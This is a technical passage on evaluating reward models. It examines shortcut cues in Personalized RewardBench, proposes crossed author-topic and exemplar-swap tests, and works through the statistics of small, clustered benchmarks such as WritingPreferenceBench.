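Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a request. The best scalar model did so for 58% of requests. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model that ranked all four responses at once, did so for only 16%. Yet its pairwise accuracy (69.8%) was almost the same as the scalar model's, and its best-of-four accuracy was marginally higher (49.3% against 49.2%). The measure is strict, because swapping third and fourth place counts as a change. It should also be read alongside accuracy, because a model that always preferred the longest response would score 100%.

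### One user's criteria

Personalized RewardBench defines a good response by what a particular user wants. Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by a list of about five points that the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses to each question. It received the list for the preferred response, and for the rejected one it was told to avoid those points while still answering well. Human annotators rated every response, and Gemini rewrote the ones they criticised, changing 156 pairs in a first round and 26 in a second.

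The pairs are easy to judge when the user's preferences are known. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 98% to 99% of pairs when given the list and the user's profile, and in 72% to 76% when given neither.

Ma and colleagues ran three checks for shortcuts. The first measured word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The two responses in a pair overlapped by about 0.4, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that they are close in style. The preferred responses overlapped with the user's list by 0.30 to 0.34, and the rejected ones by 0.18 to 0.21. We would expect this gap if the preferred responses cover the right points. But it also means a model with access to the list could do well by counting shared words, much as a personal reward model could do well by matching an exemplar's subject.

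The second check tested whether simple classifiers could tell preferred from rejected responses by style alone. One classifier used the frequencies of 150 common words such as "the" and "of", and the other used features such as length, sentence length and punctuation. Their accuracies ranged from 61% to 65%, well above 50%, although Ma and colleagues conclude that style cannot reliably separate the responses. If the classifiers judged one response at a time, as their features suggest, comparing the two responses in a pair would probably work better. If the scores for preferred and rejected responses are normally distributed with equal spread, 65% on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs, which is as good as most of the reward models in the benchmark. This shows that a style cue exists, but it doesn't show that the reward models used it, because the classifiers had trained on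 pairs from the benchmark and the reward models had not.

For the third check, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reworded every response. The accuracy of six scalar models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the models probably did not depend on Gemini's exact phrasing. However, the 8B Skywork model scored 62.0% on the original responses in this check but averaged 68.5% in the benchmark's main results. This gap is unexplained and larger than any change from the rewording.

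None of the three checks changes the user. Most of the reward models scored between 60% and 75% without any information about the user, which Ma and colleagues attribute to an overlap between what individuals want and what most people consider a good answer. Their human ratings support this. The rejected responses were good in general, but annotators still rated them less helpful than the preferred ones, by 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 5, so a judge of general quality could use that difference to choose between them. Paraphrasing would not remove the difference, because it keeps the content.

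A direct test would keep the same two responses but replace the user with one who prefers the other response. Personalized RewardBench doesn't allow this test because it has only one user for each question. Giving the model another user's profile would show whether its choice depends on the profile, but nobody knows which response that user would prefer.

### A two-by-two test for a personal reward model

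When two factors may both influence a choice, researchers can test every combination of them. RM-Bench, the benchmark on which DynaCF improved accuracy when presentation was misleading, does this with quality and presentation. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes each prompt as having three preferred and three rejected responses, with one of each in a concise style, a detailed style, and a detailed style with formatting. Comparing every preferred response with every rejected one gives nine pairs.

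Crossing, as in RM-Bench, can separate models that score similarly on an ordinary test such as RewardBench. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of reward models on both. SteerLM-RM-70B scores 88.8% on RewardBench but 52.5% on RM-Bench, little better than guessing. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model, which lists the differences between two responses and marks which ones matter before it judges, scores 86.1% and 76.1%. RM-Bench also contains subtler errors than RewardBench, so presentation may not explain the whole gap.

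The same design would suit a personal reward model, with author and topic as the two factors. CMCC already has the necessary texts, because every student answered all six questions in every genre. The accuracies in the following example are calculated from invented models.

The exemplar is an email about marijuana by a student, Ana. The candidates are four blog posts. Ana and Ben each wrote one about marijuana and one about the Iraq war. The exemplar has to come from another genre because Ana wrote only one blog post about marijuana, and the model would otherwise receive the same text twice. Ana's post is always the right choice. A topic matcher picks the post that shares the email's subject and guesses if both or neither do. A style matcher recognises Ana's writing habits, either perfectly or 80% of the time. The mixture of the two decides 60% of pairs by style, without errors, and 40% by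 topic.

| Preferred post | Rejected post | Topic matcher | Perfect style matcher | 80% style matcher | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, marijuana | Ben, marijuana | 50% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Ana, Iraq | Ben, Iraq | 50% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Ana, marijuana | Ben, Iraq | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Ana, Iraq | Ben, marijuana | 0% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | | 50% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

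The 80% style matcher and the mixture have the same average, but only the mixture does better when topic points to Ana than when it points to Ben. If a model decides a share $t$ of pairs by topic and is right in a share $s$ of the others, its accuracies in these two rows are

$$(1-t)s + t \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-t)s.$$

The difference is $t$, whatever the value of $s$. For the mixture, it is 40 points, the share of pairs that it decides by topic. A real model may weigh both cues in every pair instead of switching between them. The difference would then still show that topic has an influence, but it would not measure topic's share as exactly.

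A test made up only of pairs like those in the third row could not distinguish the topic matcher from the perfect style matcher, because the two never disagree on such pairs. The fourth row is the most informative because they always disagree there.

The first two rows both remove topic as a cue, but the first leaves other cues besides style. Ana probably expresses the same opinion about marijuana in her email and her blog post, and may repeat an argument or anecdote, so a model could choose her post without recognising her style. These cues would help much less when both posts are about Iraq. A clear drop from the first row to the second would therefore suggest that the model matches opinions or arguments.

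### Swapping the exemplar

A model can still pass the two-by-two test with a rule that ignores the exemplar. If Ana writes longer posts than Ben, a model that prefers long posts gets every row right. Swapping the exemplar exposes this rule. The model judges the same two candidates twice, say the posts about Iraq, once with Ana's email about marijuana as the exemplar and once with Ben's. Its choice should change from Ana's post to Ben's. Randomly shuffling the exemplars would show only whether accuracy falls, whereas this swap gives each exemplar its own right answer.

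The illustration uses the same mixture as before and a second one that decides 40% of judgements by length instead of topic. Each guess a model makes is independent of the others.

| Model | Single judgements correct | Both judgements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect style matcher | 100% | 100% |
| Topic matcher | 50% | 25% |
| Always prefers the longer post | 50% | 0% |
| Style 60%, topic 40% | 80% | 64% |
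| Style 60%, length 40% | 80% | 60% |

The second mixture is always right when the exemplar's author wrote the longer post, but right 60% of the time when the other student did. The difference shows the influence of length, which can't be seen in the 80% average.

A swap that doesn't control for topic could badly mislead. If Ana's email and post were both about marijuana, and Ben's were both about Iraq, the topic matcher would get both judgements right, but it would get both wrong if the emails exchanged subjects. The swap therefore has to use the pairs from the two-by-two test, where the researcher knows which answer topic matching would give.

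A model could do well on both tests by identifying Ana from something unrelated to style, such as her name at the end of the email and the post. Researchers would need to remove such details before testing, as the PAN competition's organisers did with names and places.

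## How much a few genres and authors can show

Li and colleagues' unseen-genre test has 439 pairs, but they come from only three authors and three genres, which may be too few to give a reliable answer even if the test is well designed.

### The margin on 439 pairs

Suppose a researcher draws $N$ pairs at random from a very large supply, and a model has the same chance $p$ of ranking each one correctly. Its accuracy will vary a little from draw to draw. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

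$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.923\times 0.077}{439}} \approx 0.013.$$

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which is 2.5 points for PersRM-R1-7B's 92.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 89.4% to 94.4% here, so the correction is slight with 439 independent pairs.

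The drop of 2.3 points from emails and essays is too small to distinguish from chance. Li and colleagues do not say how many of the 334 pairs in their other test are emails and essays. Even if all of them were, the margin of error on the drop would be 3.5 points.

PersRM-R1-7B's lead over RM-R1-7B is also uncertain. Evan Miller (2024) advises in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions, because this cancels much of the variation in difficulty. PersRM-R1-7B made about 34 errors on the unseen genres and RM-R1-7B about 45. If they had no errors in common, exactly one model would be right on 79 pairs, and the lead of 11 pairs would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{79}\approx 9$. The lead would be statistically significant only if the models shared at least 24 errors. The published totals do not show how many they shared.

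### Three authors

These margins assume that the pairs are independent, which they are not. If one student has unusually distinctive writing habits, all the pairs built around that student are easier. Pairs also share texts. Each CMCC student wrote 18 texts in the three unseen genres, so the three students supplied at most 54 exemplars, each used in about eight pairs on average.

Survey statisticians adjust for such clusters with the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well it works for evaluations of language models. With $m$ pairs per author and a within-author correlation of $\rho$, the design effect and the effective number of pairs are

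$$\text{deff} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\text{deff}}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation in correct and incorrect rankings that comes from differences between authors. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy by author, so $\rho$ is unknown. With 439 pairs from three authors, $m$ is about 146, and even a small correlation has a large effect:

| Assumed $\rho$ | Typical spread of accuracy between authors (points) | Effective number of pairs | 95% margin (points) |
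|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 439 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 179 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 53 | 7.2 |
| 0.10 | 8.4 | 28 | 9.8 |

A correlation of 0.05 is not extreme. Qiu found a median of 0.034 among programming tasks from the same software repository, and about 0.74 among variants of the same school mathematics question.

Collecting more pairs from the same three students would hardly help. At $\rho = 0.05$, the effective number of pairs cannot exceed $3/\rho = 60$, however many the researcher collects. The same 439 pairs spread evenly over 21 authors would be equivalent to about 220 independent pairs.

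The 19.9-point gain over the base model is more reliable than the small differences between models. If the design effect were the same for this comparison, the margin of error would be about 14 points. It is probably smaller, because authors who are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other. PersRM-R1-7B also gained 16.2 points on news stories by three other authors.

Even the 7-point margin is unreliable, because three authors are too few to show how much authors differ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this variation from the test itself. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, they were three times as large as unclustered ones, but the method needs many clusters. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole clusters. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 82% of the time when the tasks came from four repositories,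 53% with two and never with one. A researcher who used only the three authors' average accuracies would have to replace the multiplier 1.96 with 4.30, which would increase the margin from 7.2 points to about 16 and extend the interval past 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster gave reliable intervals on small tests, but they simulated the data from the same model they used to analyse it. With only three real authors, the result would depend heavily on what the researcher assumed about differences between authors.

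Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from other data and uses it to widen the ordinary interval. On the programming tasks, this brought coverage back to 94% or 95%. Li and colleagues could estimate $\rho$ from the 18 CMCC students in their training set, by testing models that never trained on those students' pairs. That would follow Qiu's advice to use at least 15 sources. But $\rho$ can differ between models, so an estimate from RM-R1-7B might not suit PersRM-R1-7B. It can also reflect the mix of pairs, since a student whose pairs included more near-copies would seem easier to recognise.

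### Three genres

Blogs, interviews and chats are also a small, non-random sample of genres. Li and colleagues took them from the six genres in CMCC. Blogs resemble essays, which were in the training data, and the same students answered the same questions in every genre. Letters of complaint, film scripts or technical manuals might give quite different results.

Li and colleagues report one accuracy for all three genres. If each supplied a third of the pairs, the 92.3% could come from 94%, 92% and 91%, or from 97%, 97% and 83%. Even in the first case, the prediction for a fourth genre would be vague. If genres were random draws from a normal distribution, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the three scores, the 95% prediction interval would extend

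$$4.30\times s\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac13} \approx 4.30\times 1.53\times 1.155 \approx 7.6$$

points either side of the average. In the second case it would extend 40 points.

This uncertainty matters only for claims about untested genres. A company that needed a reward model only for blogs, interviews and chats would have tested every genre it cared about. Survey statisticians multiply the variation between sources by $1-t/T$, where $t$ is the number of sources tested and $T$ the number of interest. For this company the factor is zero, because $t=T$. Li and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, about underlying principles of preference.

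Leave-one-genre-out testing, which Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues used for their classifiers, would make fuller use of CMCC. Each of the six genres would be held out in turn and scored separately, so a high score on an easy genre could not obscure a low score on another. A second model of the same kind could be trained on the same number of pairs, including some from the held-out genre. Because both models would be tested on the same pairs, the difference between their scores would not come from one model facing a harder genre.

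Six genres are still few, and the six training sets overlap, so the results are not independent. The researcher also has to keep the test authors out of training. Splitting the 21 students into seven groups of three would take 42 training runs, but every student would contribute to the test. All six questions would remain in the training data in every run, so a model could still succeed by matching topics.

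### Points or log-odds

PersRM-R1-7B lost fewer points than its base model on the unseen genres, but its error rate rose by a larger proportion. A similar conflict appears in log-odds, which compare the chance of a correct ranking with the chance of an error:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Model | Emails and essays | Unseen genres | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
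| Base model | 75.8% | 72.4% | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| PersRM-R1-7B | 94.6% | 92.3% | 2.3 | 0.38 |

Training shrank the accuracy gap between familiar and unseen genres by about a third in percentage points but doubled it in log-odds. The base model made 3.1 correct rankings per error on familiar genres and 2.6 on unseen ones, while PersRM-R1-7B made 17.5 and 12.0.

Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more errors to expect. Log-odds and the probit scale are better for comparing models with very different accuracies. The gap between two scores in the Bradley–Terry model is also measured in log-odds. Bowyer and colleagues give methods for comparing models in both percentage points and log-odds. A researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

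The two models' drops in accuracy differ by 1.1 percentage points, or 0.20 in log-odds. Chance could explain either difference. The margins of error would be 5.6 points and 0.53 even if all 334 pairs in the other test were emails and essays, all pairs were independent, and the two models' errors overlapped as much as possible.

### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a much larger test with results for each genre. The team released the benchmark in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. The benchmark has 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, and measures general rather than personal preference. Its eight genres are functional documents, promotional writing, non-fiction, fiction, humour, poetry, scriptwriting and role-playing.

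Two writing teachers drafted tasks in 51 narrower categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them. One task was to write a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the task. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of responses qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths did not differ too much.

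Only four annotators judged the English texts and seven the Chinese, so the labels are also clustered by annotator. The control for length also seems loose. In English, preferred responses average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for part of this gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792, so length could still help a model pick the preferred response.

The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% over both languages, which Ying and colleagues call indistinguishable from guessing. But there are real differences within that average. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the English pairs, almost nine standard errors above 50% if the pairs are independent.

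The best generative model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues contrast the 81.8% with the scalar average and conclude that reasoning before scoring may be necessary for judging subjective quality. But the three generative models averaged 64.6% across both languages, and the weakest scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese, similar to the scalar models. Fourteen general language models used as judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reasoned at length had no consistent advantage.

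Individual models' accuracy varied widely between genres. AceMath-7B, a scalar model that Nvidia built for mathematics, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Ying and colleagues interpret such swings as a sign that models rely on genre-specific heuristics instead of general principles of good writing.

### Which swings exceed chance

The published scores suggest that some genres are very small. Of the 21 models' scores on Chinese poetry, 20 are multiples of one eleventh, such as 18.2% (2 of 11) and 63.6% (7 of 11). The exception is 90.0%, which would fit 9 of 10. The Chinese part therefore most likely has 11 poetry pairs. The same reasoning gives 11 pairs for scriptwriting and 13 for role-playing, and the inferred counts for all eight genres add up to 600. Weighted by these counts, AceMath-7B's genre scores average 53.5%, which matches its reported total.

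These counts are inferences, and they conflict with Ying and colleagues' statement that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language. But they fit the design, in which fiction combines 15 of the narrower categories, while poetry, scriptwriting and role-playing are one category each.

A model that guesses on 11 pairs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{11}} \approx 15 \text{ points}.$$

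A model that guesses will get two or fewer right about 3% of the time. If 21 models guessed independently, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one doing that badly.

The WritingPreferenceBench website lists the best and worst genres of ten models. Fourteen of the 20 entries are poetry, scriptwriting or role-playing, which together contain only 6% of the pairs by the inferred counts. Small samples tend to produce the most extreme scores, so this pattern is weak evidence of instability. In Chinese, a model with a true accuracy of 50% in every genre would have a standard deviation of about 10 points across the eight genres by chance alone, and the four scalar models' average is 11.

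Larger genres provide better evidence. The table compares some of the largest differences in accuracy with two margins, one for two genres chosen in advance and one that allows for picking the largest of the 28 differences among eight genres. Both margins treat the preference pairs as independent, and the numbers of pairs are inferred.

| Model and language | Lower score (pairs) | Higher score (pairs) | Swing | Margin, chosen in advance | Margin, widest of 28 |
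|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B, Chinese | Poetry, 18.2% (11) | Role-playing, 61.5% (13) | 43.3 | 40.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, English | Scriptwriting, 34.8% (23) | Poetry, 80.0% (25) | 45.2 | 28.3 | 45.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, Chinese | Promotional, 44.9% (118) | Fiction, 80.2% (172) | 35.3 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese | Promotional, 56.1% (105) | Fiction, 86.4% (184) | 30.3 | 12.0 | 19.1 |

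AceMath-7B's swing could easily be chance, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's in English is borderline. The two swings between promotional writing and fiction are smaller, but chance is very unlikely to explain them. All 14 general language models did 17 to 38 points better on Chinese fiction than on Chinese promotional writing.

Accuracy therefore varies between genres, but this doesn't establish that the models rely on heuristics. When so many models score poorly on the same genre, its pairs may be harder to judge. The annotators also applied different standards to different genres, looking for believable dialogue in scripts and rewarding deliberate nonsense in some of the humour. A model could learn sound principles for judging fiction that don't help it judge advertisements.

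Another apparent failure may be a mistake in the table. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, including a well-below-chance 33.9% on fiction, which has more than 300 pairs. They differ only on functional documents (48.0% and 49.0%), yet their English averages and standard deviations are identical. Two models with different bases and training are unlikely to agree so closely, so one row may be a faulty copy of the other. Leaving out one of them would raise the scalar average only from 52.7% to 53.5%, but it is unclear which model the 33.9% belongs to.

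Later users of the benchmark may have even less data for each genre. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs across all eight genres, an average of 33 per genre. With 33 pairs, the margin of error on a score near 50% would be about 17 points.

### What to report

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error beside each score. For PersRM-R1-7B, this means stating that the 92.3% comes from 439 pairs, three authors and three genres. Separate scores for each author in each genre, with the number of pairs in each, would show whether one author or one genre accounted for most of the errors.

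Scores on such small groups need confidence intervals suited to small samples. AceMath-7B got 2 of 11 rankings right. The usual formula gives an interval from −5% to 41%, which is impossible because accuracy can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 5% to 48%.

According to the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it and what they assumed. The 2.5-point margin on PersRM-R1-7B's score covers only the choice of pairs, not the choice of authors and genres or the randomness of training. Li and colleagues could measure the randomness of training by training the model several times. Publishing each model's result on every pair would let other researchers compare models pair by pair and on either scale.

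Researchers can also calculate in advance how large a test they need. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models four times out of five takes about 969 independent questions. The same number applies to a pairwise test if exactly one of the two models is right on about 11% of pairs. If each author contributes ten pairs and the within-author correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so the test would need about 1,400 pairs from 140 authors. CMCC has only 21 authors, but the CROSSNEWS test set has 500.
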